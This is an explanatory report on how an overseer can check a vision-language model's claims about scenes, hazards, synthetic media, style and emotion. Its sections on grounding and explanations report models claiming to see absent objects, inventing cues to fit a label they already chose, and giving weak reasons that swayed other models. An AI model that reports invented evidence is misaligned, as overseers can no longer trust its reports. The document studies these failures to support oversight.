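Their model claimed to see an absent target in 2.2% of the substituted crops and denied a visible one in 8.7%. Its accuracy on V\* was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for the model it started from, so reporting faithfully didn't reduce accuracy. It did worse when it chose its own crops, claiming to see the target in 18.2% of those that missed it, although only about 5% of its first crops missed. This is the most encouraging result so far, but it concerns whether a target is in a crop, and the analyst also has to know what follows from three true observations.

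### The unsafe stack, step by step

A bounding box can't show how far the stack leans, because its sides are always vertical. The analyst asks for two points, at the middle of the stack's top and base. The top point is 12 pixels to the right of the base point over a height of 150 pixels, a lean of 4.6 degrees. But the upright of a rack beside the stack, which should be vertical, also appears to lean right by 4 pixels over the same height, so the camera is probably tilted. Subtracting those 4 pixels leaves 8, or about 3 degrees. The two points wouldn't show a lean towards or away from the camera.

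The crop shows a snapped board in the pallet but not what is on top of it. She widens the view and finds this stack standing on the pallet.

The model's crop covers only the upper two crates, so a strap could be lower down. But a strap around the stack would cross its front, and a crop of the whole front shows none.

All three observations hold up, after she has replaced one grounding output and widened two.

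**The verdict.** The stack is five half-metre crates high and one wide. If the crates were equally heavy and moved as one block, it would tip at about 11 degrees. If heavy crates near the top raised the centre of mass from 1.25 to 1.75 metres, it would tip at about 8. Either way, a lean of 3 degrees isn't enough to topple it. It could still fall if the pallet gave way, a forklift bumped it or a crate slid, but the frame doesn't show the weights or how much load the pallet can still bear. The verdict must depend on assumptions about these, which are missing from the fourth step.

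Because the model supplied boxes, the analyst can check the lean, the pallet and the strap herself, and has to trust the model only on how they combine. That is progress, but the three good crops can easily make the whole argument look verified when nobody has checked the step that contains the verdict.

A specific site rule could replace that step. If the rule requires workers to take down any stack on a damaged pallet, the pallet crop alone settles the claim.

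### True steps that mislead

The fourth step also implicitly claims that nothing else in view changes the conclusion. Like an exact count, that claim depends on the whole frame. Suppose that clear plastic wrap holds the crates together and that the stack leans towards a wall it stands against. A model could cite the wrap, the wall and the small angle of the lean, and conclude that the stack is safe. Every step in both chains would be true, and every crop would pass its check.

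This can happen even when the model is honest. In an example from *LookWise* (2026), a model was asked what is prohibited when driving on a street and correctly answered "speeding". When it also received a crop of the street's signs, which read "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!", it answered "slow down". The crop was genuine and relevant, but it led the model to repeat the most prominent words instead of answering the question.

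Opening more of the model's crops won't reveal what it left out, but three other requests might:

- **The opposite case.** In a new conversation, the analyst asks for the best argument that the stack is safe, with a box for each step. A second model may find points that the first one tends to miss.
- **A fixed list.** She takes the questions from the site's standard or an inspector's checklist and asks for a box for each, so the model no longer chooses which features to mention.
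- **The same steps for other stacks.** If six of the eight other stacks in view lean as much and seven have no strap, those two observations don't explain why the model singled out this one, and its verdict probably rests on the pallet.

When the analyst looks for evidence that the stack is safe, she finds the plastic wrap and the wall. She records a 3-degree lean, a broken pallet, no strap, plastic wrap and a wall on the right, but doesn't record that the stack is unsafe. She then sends someone to look at the pallet.

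## Checking the kind of scene from a list of cues

The report calls the place a loading dock. It lists four cues: a roller door, pallets wrapped in plastic and yellow lines on the floor, each marked with a box, and "the general layout", which has no box. The analyst could settle the matter faster by looking up the camera on a site plan. An overseer with footage from an unknown site has only the list, and has to decide how strongly it supports the claim.

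The missing box isn't necessarily a bad sign, because layout, like mood, is a property of the whole picture. People seem to use layout when they recognise places.

### Naming a place from a glance

The gist of a scene is psychologists' term for what a viewer takes in from one brief look. *The Briefest of Glances* found that people could classify unfamiliar scenes with 75% accuracy after seeing them for 19 to 67 milliseconds, depending on the task, and that accuracy peaked at about 100 milliseconds. People needed less time to judge properties of the whole scene than to name its category.

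Oliva and Torralba (2001), in *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, showed how a program could name a scene without recognising a single object. They described scenes by five properties, which they called the spatial envelope:

- naturalness (how far the scene looks natural instead of man-made)
- openness (whether there is a horizon and few things block the view)
- roughness (how large the main elements are)
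- expansion (how strongly parallel lines converge)
- ruggedness (how far the ground departs from level)

The program estimates these from the picture's energy spectrum, which records how much contrast there is at each orientation and level of detail but not where it is in the frame.

The program put 86% of outdoor photographs in the right one of four categories using only the spectrum, compared with 25% for guessing. One set of categories was coasts, countryside, forests and mountains, and the other was highways, streets, close-up city views and tall buildings. Adding coarse information about location raised accuracy to 89%. The photographs were typical examples that at least three of four judges had agreed on, so ordinary photographs would probably be harder to classify. Drawing a box on a photograph could not show an overseer the basis for a spectrum-only classification, because the spectrum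 measurement discards locations.

Oliva and Torralba also cite a finding that people can recognise common places from blobs so coarse that only 4 to 8 light-dark cycles fit across the image. A picture 16 pixels wide can hold eight cycles. An overseer who can see but may open only a few views should therefore start with a shrunken copy of the whole frame, which takes no longer to open than a crop.

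This works less well indoors, where layouts are much alike and rooms differ mainly in their objects. Wiesmann and Võ (2023), in *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, note that programs based on global properties do much worse there. They cut one object out of each of 240 photographs, pasted it on a grey background and asked 64 people which of 16 kinds of scene it came from. People were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The researchers chose easily recognised objects, so people would do worse with a random object.

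Researchers disagree about whether people recognize a scene's layout or its objects first. In *Actions at a glance*, people described objects correctly half the time after 68 milliseconds but needed 84 milliseconds for scenes. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* similarly reports that people detect animals before they recognize the kind of scene. The order hardly matters to an overseer, because a model may have used either layout or objects, and she can ask for boxes only around objects.

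### Small patches can be enough

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, an image classifier. BagNet scored every small patch of a picture separately for each label and averaged the scores, so it couldn't use the patches' layout. It was tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The correct label was among its five best guesses 87.6% of the time with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and 80.5% of the time with patches of 17 by 17.

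Most ImageNet labels name objects, not places, so this result doesn't contradict the work on layout. But it shows that a system can name a picture from local details alone. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) found that ordinary image classifiers of that kind also learn to label single patches. Both results predate today's VLMs, which may work differently.

A classifier can rely on odd details. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the photograph. If an overseer had asked BagNet for boxes around its evidence, the crops would have shown real fingers. Fingers were good evidence of a tench in that collection but would be poor evidence almost anywhere else.

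### Weighing cues against a rival

To check a scene label, the overseer has to compare it with other labels that the same picture might fit.

1. Ask the model to list the objects and fixtures in view, with a box for each, before it names the place.
2. Open the boxes.
3. Write down the likeliest rival labels and what each kind of place would normally show.
4. Ask for boxes around those things too, and open views of the places where they would be.
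5. Weigh each confirmed cue by how much likelier it is under the label than under the strongest rival.

The weight in the last step is a likelihood ratio, the share of loading docks that show the cue divided by the share of rival places that do. If the cues are independent within each kind of place, their ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

The analyst compares the dock with one alternative, a shop storeroom. If the roller door, the wrapped pallets and the floor lines are each three times as likely in a dock as in a storeroom, together they multiply the odds of a dock by 27. If she starts from even odds, a dock becomes 96% likely. If she had thought a storeroom nine times as likely as a dock beforehand, the same cues would give odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a dock, or 75%.

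A cue can be very common in a place and still have a ratio close to 1. *Statistics of high-level scene context* (Greene, 2013) analysed 3,499 photographs with 48,167 hand-labelled objects, and some real ratios can be calculated from its data.

| Object | Share of one kind of room | Share of a rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 81% of bedrooms | 83% of living rooms | 0.98 |
| Chair | 99% of conference rooms | 98% of dining rooms | 1.01 |
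| Sink | 77% of bathrooms | 63% of kitchens | 1.2 |
| Painting | 55% of dining rooms | 35% of conference rooms | 1.6 |

A model that pointed to a pillow to show that a room was a bedroom would be citing an object that is present and typical of bedrooms but doesn't help distinguish a bedroom from a living room. A missing object can also be weak evidence. Only 62% of the kitchens had a visible stove, so a room without one may still be a kitchen.

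The analyst has no such counts for loading docks, so her ratios of 3 are guesses. If each ratio were 2, the three cues together would multiply the odds by 8, and if each were 4, they would multiply the odds by 64.

### When three cues count as one

The multiplication also overstates the evidence if the cues tend to occur together. A shop that receives goods by the pallet probably has a roller door to bring them through. Among places with such a door, wrapped pallets might be only 1.5 times more likely in a dock, and among places with both, floor lines might be only 1.2 times more likely. The product would then be 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4, a fifth of what she calculated. BagNet's averaging has the same weakness. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

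Cues that the model leaves out also affect the odds. Suppose each cue is visible in 60% of docks and 20% of storerooms, so seeing one triples the odds that the scene is a dock. A cue is absent from 40% of docks and 80% of storerooms, so each missing cue halves the odds. If the analyst looked for six such independent cues and found three, she should multiply the odds by 27 / 8, or about 3.4. If the model mentioned only the three it found, and she ignored the rest, she would multiply them by 27 instead.

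### Cues inferred from the label

A model that has already labeled a scene "loading dock" may list what loading docks usually contain. Suppose it mentions a cue 95% of the time when the cue is there and 80% of the time when it isn't. At the frequencies above, it would mention the cue for 89% of docks and 83% of storerooms, a ratio of 1.07. Three such mentions multiply the odds of a dock over a storeroom by only about 1.2, so the list adds almost no evidence for the label before the analyst opens any crops.

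*Believing without Seeing* cites earlier studies in which VLMs invented visual details, and its own examples include details distorted to fit an answer. One model called a crowded surface "empty" and explained that a black cat was the only object on it, although the same sentence put the cat in front of a computer screen. An overseer with only the text might have caught this contradiction. Such examples don't show how often models add an object because it usually appears in that kind of scene. But doing so would be consistent with two findings from earlier sections, that models describe the usual version of a familiar thing and that they draw boxes around things that aren't there.

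The analyst can test whether the model is making up cues to fit the label by changing the label. In a new conversation, she tells the model that the place is a shop storeroom and asks what shows this. If the model reports price tags and shelves of goods, and the crops show neither, she should disregard every unboxed cue in the original list, including the layout.

### Fidelity and contrastiveness

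*Believing without Seeing*, published in its final form in July 2026, offers two ways to score an explanation for someone who can't see the picture. In its main example, a model had to say whether a photograph was taken in the morning, at noon, in the afternoon or at dawn. It chose noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows that it said suggested the sun was at its peak. The right answer was afternoon. The shadows didn't show this, and the explanation didn't give the time on the clock. The explanation still scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on three older metrics designed for text.

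The first new score, Visual Fidelity, measures how many of the details are really in the picture. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, each worded so that "yes" confirms one detail. A VLM then answers them from the image:

Visual Fidelity = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

The noon explanation scored 0.50.

The second, Contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out the other answers. Software hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation and turns each answer into a sentence, such as "the photo was taken at noon". A separate model, which doesn't see the picture, estimates the probability that the explanation implies each sentence:

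Contrastiveness = P(explanation implies the chosen answer) / sum of P(explanation implies each possible answer)

The probability was 0.98 for noon, but still 0.72 for afternoon, and 0.01 for morning. If the probability for dawn was close to zero, noon's share of the total was 0.98 / 1.71, or 0.57.

An explanation can have high fidelity without mentioning the decisive cue. If the model had written only that there was daylight and a clock on a building, fidelity would be 1 because both details are true, but Contrastiveness would be low because both fit morning and afternoon equally well. An invented detail such as "The clock reads twelve" would give high Contrastiveness whatever the clock showed, so fidelity is needed to detect the error. The researchers therefore also multiply the two scores.

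Even the product of fidelity and Contrastiveness can miss an omission, such as that of the plastic wrap around the unsafe stack. If a sign beside the roller door reads "Stockroom" but is missing from the model's list of cues, fidelity is still 1 and Contrastiveness may still be high. Only a search for cues that count against the label would find the sign.

### How well the scores pick out wrong answers

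The researchers tested the scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets, with answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher correct answers scored than wrong ones, averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | Visual Fidelity | Contrastiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (common-sense questions about photographs) | 0.115 | 0.258 | 0.301 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 0.102 | −0.001 | 0.056 |
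| MMMU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.126 |

The scores did worst on the questions closest to what a blind overseer would ask. For GPT-4o on VizWiz, the product was 0.082 *higher* for wrong answers than for right ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

The researchers mainly blame strict marking. One photograph showed a skyline with a bank's logo on a tower, and GPT-4o's answer, "downtown Toronto", counted as wrong because the dataset's reference answers were ones such as "tall buildings". An expert examined 20 of GPT-4o's answers that had been marked wrong despite a fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid. Strict marking explains less for Qwen2.5-VL, whose scores on VizWiz also separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly. Only 5 of its 20 comparable answers were valid.

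Contrastiveness has another problem with open questions, since it needs a list of rival answers. VizWiz doesn't supply one, so GPT-4o had to invent the rivals. When the researchers replaced A-OKVQA's answer choices with invented ones, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank by about 0.13 for each model. The overseer of a loading dock also has no list of other places it might be.

### What people did with the scores

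In the user study, participants saw a question and LLaVA's answer and explanation, but no picture. They judged whether the answer was correct, or chose "unsure". LLaVA's answer was wrong for half of the 100 questions in each set, and 30 people made a total of 300 judgments in each version of the study. The table gives the results for A-OKVQA. "Unsure" responses were excluded when calculating accuracy.

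| What people saw with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity as a number | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Visual Fidelity as a list of details | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| The product of the two scores | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

Showing the product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut false belief by 15.4. But showing a random score cut false belief by 10 points, so much of that drop may come from the reminder that the answer could be wrong. The random score also made people reject more right answers and left accuracy almost unchanged, so the gain in accuracy seems to depend on a meaningful score.

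The list named some details that the second model had confirmed and some that it hadn't. The list worked much better than the same information given as a percentage, which suggests that an overseer should ask *which* cues failed. On VizWiz, the list raised accuracy from 59.4% to 69.1% and cut false belief from 55.3% to 42.0%.

People still believed 45% of the wrong A-OKVQA answers even when shown the best score. The participants weren't recruited for being blind, and all had degrees, so the results may differ for the people who most need such scores. The explanations also came from an old, small model that was asked to justify an answer it had already given. Asking for the answer first is most likely to produce cues written to fit a label, which is a good reason to ask for the cues first.

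### What remains when every cue checks out

The analyst opens the three crops and finds the door, the pallets and the lines. She also looks for shelves of goods, price labels and a stockroom sign, but finds none. If her guesses are about right, the cues she found favour a dock over a storeroom by a factor of between 5 and 27. The absence of the storeroom cues favours a dock further.

She still hasn't compared the dock with every alternative. A factory's packing area might show all three cues as often as a dock does, in which case the cues don't favour either. If the model also relied on the layout, she can't tell how much the layout contributed, but she can show a colleague the shrunken frame for a second and ask what kind of place it is, without revealing the label first.

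The label is also ambiguous, because "loading dock" can describe how a place was built or how it is used. If a shop now used an old loading dock to store stock, the door and the floor lines would still be there, but the place would be a loading dock only in the first sense. A single frame may not show how the place is used, but the analyst has ten hours of footage. She asks the model for a timestamp of a lorry unloading at the door, since one such clip would be better evidence of use than any list of fixtures.

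## Judging style, origin and whether media is synthetic

The model's claim that the warehouse footage is authentic came with no region, timestamp or other evidence, so the analyst first has to find out what "authentic" means. It could mean that no AI made or altered the recording, that nobody edited it by any means, or that it shows this warehouse on the stated date. A real recording from last year, presented as last week's, would pass every test for synthetic media. When she asks, the model replies that it detected no sign of AI.

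A claim about a recording's style or origin, or about whether it is synthetic, is a whole-signal claim. The signs might be spread so thinly over the recording that no single crop contains enough of them to detect.

### Flaws a box can show, and traces it can't

A synthetic image may contain local artefacts, visible flaws in one place such as a hand with six fingers, garbled lettering or a reflection that doesn't match its object. It may also carry statistical traces, faint regularities across many pixels. For instance, many generators enlarge a smaller internal version of the picture, which leaves patterns in how neighbouring pixels differ. Real cameras leave traces too, because some points on a sensor are slightly more sensitive than others.

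Suppose a trace shifts each pixel's brightness, in a known pattern, by a hundredth of the normal random variation. A program that adds up the evidence from *n* pixels finds that the trace grows in proportion to *n* and the random variation only to √*n*, so the trace stands out by

0.01 × √n standard deviations

The score for a whole frame of 640 by 400 pixels is about 5, which almost never happens by chance. It falls to about 0.5 for a crop of 64 by 40 pixels, a level chance alone would reach nearly a third of the time. The evidence is therefore strong for the frame as a whole but too weak in a crop that small to pin to a region.

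Detectors seem to rely mostly on evidence of this kind. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 12 people outline the visible flaws in images from 13 generators, which gave 3,035 usable fakes. They compared the outlines with heatmaps of the areas that influenced seven detectors. The overlap was at most 9%, and the detectors were not consistently better at catching fakes with visible flaws than fakes without them. Several detectors were barely more accurate than guessing, so their heatmaps are weak evidence, but the detector with the 9% overlap was the best of them, with 82.5% accuracy. Another detector highlighted mainly smooth backgrounds. An overseer who opened crops there would see nothing wrong, even if the verdict was right.

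Training a detector to look at the visible flaws raised its accuracy from 85.7% to 87.1% on the researchers' own test and by 3 points on one outside collection, but made almost no difference on two others.

A malformed hand is better evidence for an overseer, because she can open the crop and see it. But developers have good reason to remove the flaws that people notice, so such flaws grow rarer as generators improve, and the model's "no sign of AI" becomes weaker evidence that an image is real. If real images never had visible flaws, finding none would cut the odds of a fake by 60% when 60% of fakes had them, but by only 10% when 10% did.

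### A flag is a test result

A detector's verdict is like the result of a medical test, and its meaning depends on how common the condition is. Suppose that 2% of the clips an overseer receives are synthetic, and that a detector catches 95% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. Out of 10,000 clips:

- 200 are synthetic, and the detector flags 190 of them.
- 9,800 are real, and the detector flags 490 of them.

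The detector flags 680 clips, of which 190, or 28%, are synthetic. An overseer who rejected every flagged clip would be wrong nearly three times out of four. Accepting unflagged clips is much safer, since only 10 of the 9,320, or about 0.1%, are synthetic.

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a clip is synthetic by 95 / 5, or 19. If one clip in five were synthetic, perhaps because the clips came from people with a motive to cheat, a flagged clip would have an 83% chance of being synthetic. The analyst therefore has to ask where her file came from before she can interpret any verdict on it.

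Real detectors catch far fewer fakes than the invented one, although some raise fewer false alarms. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and VLMs on 600 fakes that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. The last column applies their error rates to the example above.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged | Flagged images that are fake, if 2% of all images are |
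|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 27% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 19% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 3% |

The first three are general-purpose models and the last two are specialist detectors. FakeVLM catches the most fakes, but a flag from it is almost no evidence that an image is fake. Even Gemini's 44% is uncertain, because its false-alarm rate was measured on only 10 photographs. Chance error in that rate alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 30% to 62%.

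### Which error rates to ask for

A vendor's single accuracy figure is of little use to an overseer, who needs separate rates for missed fakes and false alarms, measured on files like hers.

**Current generators.** In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained three conventional detectors on one collection of images. The detectors were 84% to 98% accurate on test images from the same collection, but only 49% to 65% accurate on a new set, half of it real images and half the output of ten recent generators. One detector missed almost nine in ten of the new fakes. The researchers' own detector, which zooms in on suspicious areas, fell only from 99% to 92%, so a drop this large isn't inevitable.

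Xiao and colleagues point out that detectors often label media "real" by default when they find no pattern they recognize. Output from an unfamiliar generator is therefore likely to pass, and a "real" verdict may only mean that the detector found no such pattern.

**Compressed or edited files.** Posting, screenshots and compression disturb faint traces, and editing a small area leaves most of the original photograph's traces in place. In one case from Yu and colleagues' collection, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard outside a shop was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. On 17 of 20 such pairs, most systems accepted both pictures. A safety analyst should worry more about this kind of forgery than about an entirely fabricated picture of a warehouse.

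Detectors can do far worse on material unlike the news and everyday photographs in *WildAIGC-Bench*. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on AI-made scientific figures. One trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana scored 97.57% on that generator's figures and 28.40% on figures from a GPT model. *AEGIS* (2026), which covers a broader range of academic images, found 11 generators on whose images detectors averaged below 50% accuracy. None of these rates is a good guide to accuracy on ten hours of compressed video from a fixed camera.

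All ten detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench* that use only the image did worse on it than on earlier benchmarks. The one that did best on the earlier benchmarks averaged 95% on them but 61% on *WildAIGC-Bench*, where guessing would get 50%. Running several detectors doesn't necessarily help, since 37% of the fakes got past at least three quarters of the 24 systems.

### Asking a person

A delegated checker who can see the footage is not much help in judging whether it is synthetic. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people judged sets of 20 images drawn from 120 deliberately difficult ones. They were right 54% of the time and improved only slightly with repeated attempts.

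Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 synthetic video clips. Overall accuracy was 60%. People recognised 79% of the clips generated from a still image as synthetic, but only 43% of those generated from a text prompt. They also called 36% of the real clips fake. A person calling a clip fake therefore raises the odds that it came from a text prompt rather than a camera by a factor of only 43 / 36, or 1.2.

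These viewers were untrained, and someone who knows the warehouse might notice a door on the wrong wall. But that person would be checking the footage against outside knowledge rather than judging whether it looks synthetic.

### When a model explains why an image is fake

A VLM can give reasons for a verdict of "fake", and the overseer can open a crop to check each one. Deng and colleagues found that many reasons were weak even after they told Gemini 3 Pro Preview which images were fake. They asked it to box the flaws, then had three people review each box. Some descriptions were unrelated to the contents of the box. Others called normal hands or correct lettering defective, or cited features such as smooth skin, which also appears in retouched photographs.

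To compare detectors that give reasons for their verdicts, researchers had three other VLMs rate each reason from 0 to 1 on 200 fakes. A high rating meant the flaw it cited was visible and specific to AI. The researchers' own detector averaged between 0.43 and 0.68, depending on the judge, while two earlier detectors, FakeVLM and FakeShield, averaged between 0.08 and 0.24. People might have rated the reasons differently.

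Weak reasons can still change a judge's answer. Given just the image, one judge, GLM-4.6V, labeled only 7% of the fakes as fake. When it also received one of FakeVLM's reasons, it labeled 51% as fake, even though it had rated those reasons at 0.24 on average. The other two judges hardly changed their answers. This test used only fakes, so it doesn't measure how often the same kind of reason would make a judge label a real photograph fake.

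*Mirage* (2025) reports more encouraging results: in 1,000 samples that the researchers checked by hand, the model's reasons for correctly detected fakes largely agreed with human reasoning. But the images had been chosen for their visible artefacts, which makes real flaws easier to name, and asking the model for reasons lowered its accuracy to 82%.

As a control, the analyst can ask the model to list signs of AI generation in the disputed clip, then in a clip she recorded herself on the same camera. If the model reports "unnatural shadows" in both, she can disregard that finding.

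Some of the reasons models give for judging an image real or fake rely on facts from outside the image. Kimi K3 called a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire fake partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the picture because the light and terrain looked right. A text-only overseer could look up what happened to the sign. General-purpose models also use captions and visible logos. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 posts down to the picture, GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate fell from 62% to 34%. Such models would probably do worse on an image of a warehouse nobody has written about.

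### Marks that a program can check

A program can check watermarks and signed records by calculation, so no one has to judge whether the media looks real. A text-only overseer can run the program and read the result.

A **watermark** is a pattern that the generator hides in its output using a secret key. In a simple version, the key specifies 100 bits, and a program with the key reads 100 bits back from the file. An unmarked file should match about 50 of them by chance. If the test requires at least 75 matches, an unmarked file will pass about once in 3.5 million tries. If the key is random and the bits are independent, this rate follows from the key and doesn't depend on a sample of photographs, as a detector's false-alarm rate does.

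Detection is less certain. If compression leaves each of 100 bits with a 70% chance of matching, about 70 will match, and the file will reach the 75 needed for detection only about one time in six. If the test finds no watermark, compression or cropping may have destroyed it, the generator may never add one, or the overseer may have tested for the wrong company's key.

A watermark also doesn't show how much the AI changed. A real photograph that someone sharpened with an AI tool could carry the same mark as an image generated entirely by AI.

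A **signed provenance record** works from the other end, by showing where a file came from. C2PA, the main industry standard, attaches a record of what made the file and how software later edited it. The record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the content, and the camera or software signs the record with a private key. To check it, a program

1. recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record,
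2. uses the signer's public key to verify the signature,
3. looks up the signer on a list of trusted ones.

Changing one pixel after signing changes the hash, so verification fails. A valid signature shows that the key holder vouched for the file, but not that the scene was real, since a camera that signs its files can film a screen. A missing signature shows even less, because many cameras don't sign their files and many websites remove the signature.

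The warehouse camera doesn't sign its recordings, but the site's recorder still holds the original. The analyst has the security manager calculate the original's hash, and it matches the hash of her copy, so nobody has changed the file since it left the recorder. She reports that instead of calling the recording authentic, because she is still trusting that nobody tampered with the recorder or the camera.

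### What EU law requires

Marks should become more common in the European Union because of the AI Act's transparency rules, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Professional users who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

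These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty if their systems were on the market before 2 August. Output from an older system may therefore still legally lack a mark in October 2026.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), providers should add an imperceptible watermark and, where the format allows, signed and time-stamped metadata. They should also offer a means of detection, according to the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). This matters to an overseer, who can't test for a watermark without access to the key or a service that holds it.

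Even after December, the absence of a mark won't prove that a recording is real. The marking duty exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter their input. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that content from before 2 August 2026 needs no label and that people who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose them. Someone who wants to deceive may also remove the mark or use a generator whose maker ignores the law.

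### Whose style?

A blind museum visitor might ask an app whether a painting is by Monet. A box around one brushstroke would not settle the question, because many painters made similar strokes. Style usually means features of the whole picture, such as its colours, brushwork and composition.

One way to measure it, which *DiffSim* (2024) traces to Gatys and colleagues, is a Gram matrix. A neural network measures many features at every position in the picture, such as an edge in one direction or a patch of orange. The matrix records how strongly each pair of features occurs together:

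G_ij = Σ_k F_ik × F_jk

Here F_ik is the strength of feature *i* at position *k*. The sum covers every position, so shuffling the positions would leave the matrix unchanged. Like the energy spectrum in scene recognition, the matrix contains no locations for an overseer to inspect.

A program attributes a work by comparing a description of its style with those of reference works. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) trained a model, CSD, to produce such descriptions, using a collection of images linked to their artists. CSD was better than earlier methods at finding works in the same style, and the researchers used it to study how far the image generator Stable Diffusion copies particular artists.

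"The same style" can mean the same artist, the same movement or just a similar look. Labeling style by artist puts all of Picasso's paintings in one style, although his Blue Period paintings look little like his Cubist ones. It also separates his Cubist work from Braque's, although even experts can find the two hard to tell apart. If a program matched a Cubist Picasso with a Braque, the match would be wrong if style means the artist but right if it means the movement. AI makes this harder to settle because, as *DiffSim* notes, people can combine reference images and prompts into styles that belong to no artist.

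An overseer should therefore ask which meaning the model used, which works it compared, and how similar those works are to one another. Suppose the painting scores 0.70 against Monet's works, which score between 0.60 and 0.85 against each other, while paintings by his followers score between 0.55 and 0.75 against his. The painting's score falls within both ranges, so it could as easily be by a follower as by Monet. The overseer can make this comparison from the scores alone, and it supports the claim that the painting resembles Monet's work. To establish that Monet painted it, she needs evidence from outside the image, such as sales records or a pigment test, because a good imitation would also score well.

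## Judging emotion and mood

The model attached a crop of the worker to its claim that he looks stressed. The analyst opens the crop and sees a man with one hand on the back of his neck. She thinks he looks stressed too, but she can't tell whether the model's claim is based on what she noticed, or whether he is stressed.

"Looks stressed" runs together three claims:

- The recording contains a sign, such as lowered brows or a raised voice. This is pointable.
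- Observers would call him stressed. This is a fact about observers, so she can settle it by asking some.
- He feels stressed. The recording usually leaves this underdetermined.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that many experiments on "recognising" emotion measured only whether viewers agree. Four collections of mostly posed photographs supplied the faces for two-thirds of face-perception studies from 2000 to 2020. Someone who scowls on request isn't necessarily angry, so even if 90% of viewers call him angry, their agreement doesn't show that they read his feelings correctly.

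### Facial action units

The Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, is a way to describe a face without interpreting it. It divides visible movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to one facial muscle or a small group of muscles. In unit 4, for example, the brows lower, and in unit 24 the lips press together. An overseer can ask a model for action units with start and end times, and anyone can then look for them in the clip.

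*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that people train for many weeks to code facial movements, and that experts' reliability for single movements approaches 0.80. Programs agreed with experts over 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest with less controlled photographs, their accuracy was below 83% and their F1 score below 0.65. Programs have probably improved since then.

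The camera may also be too far away. If the worker is 10 metres from it, like the one in the distance claim, his head is about 23 pixels high. Lowering his brows by half a centimetre would move them half a pixel, too little to see even in a crop. When the analyst asks for the signs behind "stressed", the model lists lowered brows, a hand on the neck and repeated looks at a watch. She strikes out the brows because the model probably inferred them from the word "stressed".

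Even a clear view of one action unit wouldn't identify an emotion. Barrett and colleagues reproduce a 2019 list of proposed expressions for 18 states, in which many units appear under several states.

| Action unit | Proposed expressions that include it |
|---|---|
| 1, inner brows raised | Fear, interest, sadness, surprise, sympathy |
| 4, brows lowered | Anger, confusion, fear, pain, sadness |
| 12, lip corners pulled up | Amusement, contentment, coyness, embarrassment, happiness, interest |
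| 24, lips pressed together | Anger, pain, sympathy |

Stress isn't one of the 18 states on the list, so the analyst has no combination to look for, even if the whole combination matters, as supporters of the list would reply.

### From a face to a feeling

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), looking mainly at reliability and specificity. Reliability is how often people in an emotional state make the expected face, and specificity is how rarely they make it when they are not in that state.

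Reliability was weak. The largest cited analysis combined 76 studies of 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.31 on average. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 gave the smile that supposedly shows real happiness, with raised cheeks and wrinkles around the eyes. All eight were interacting with somebody when they smiled this way.

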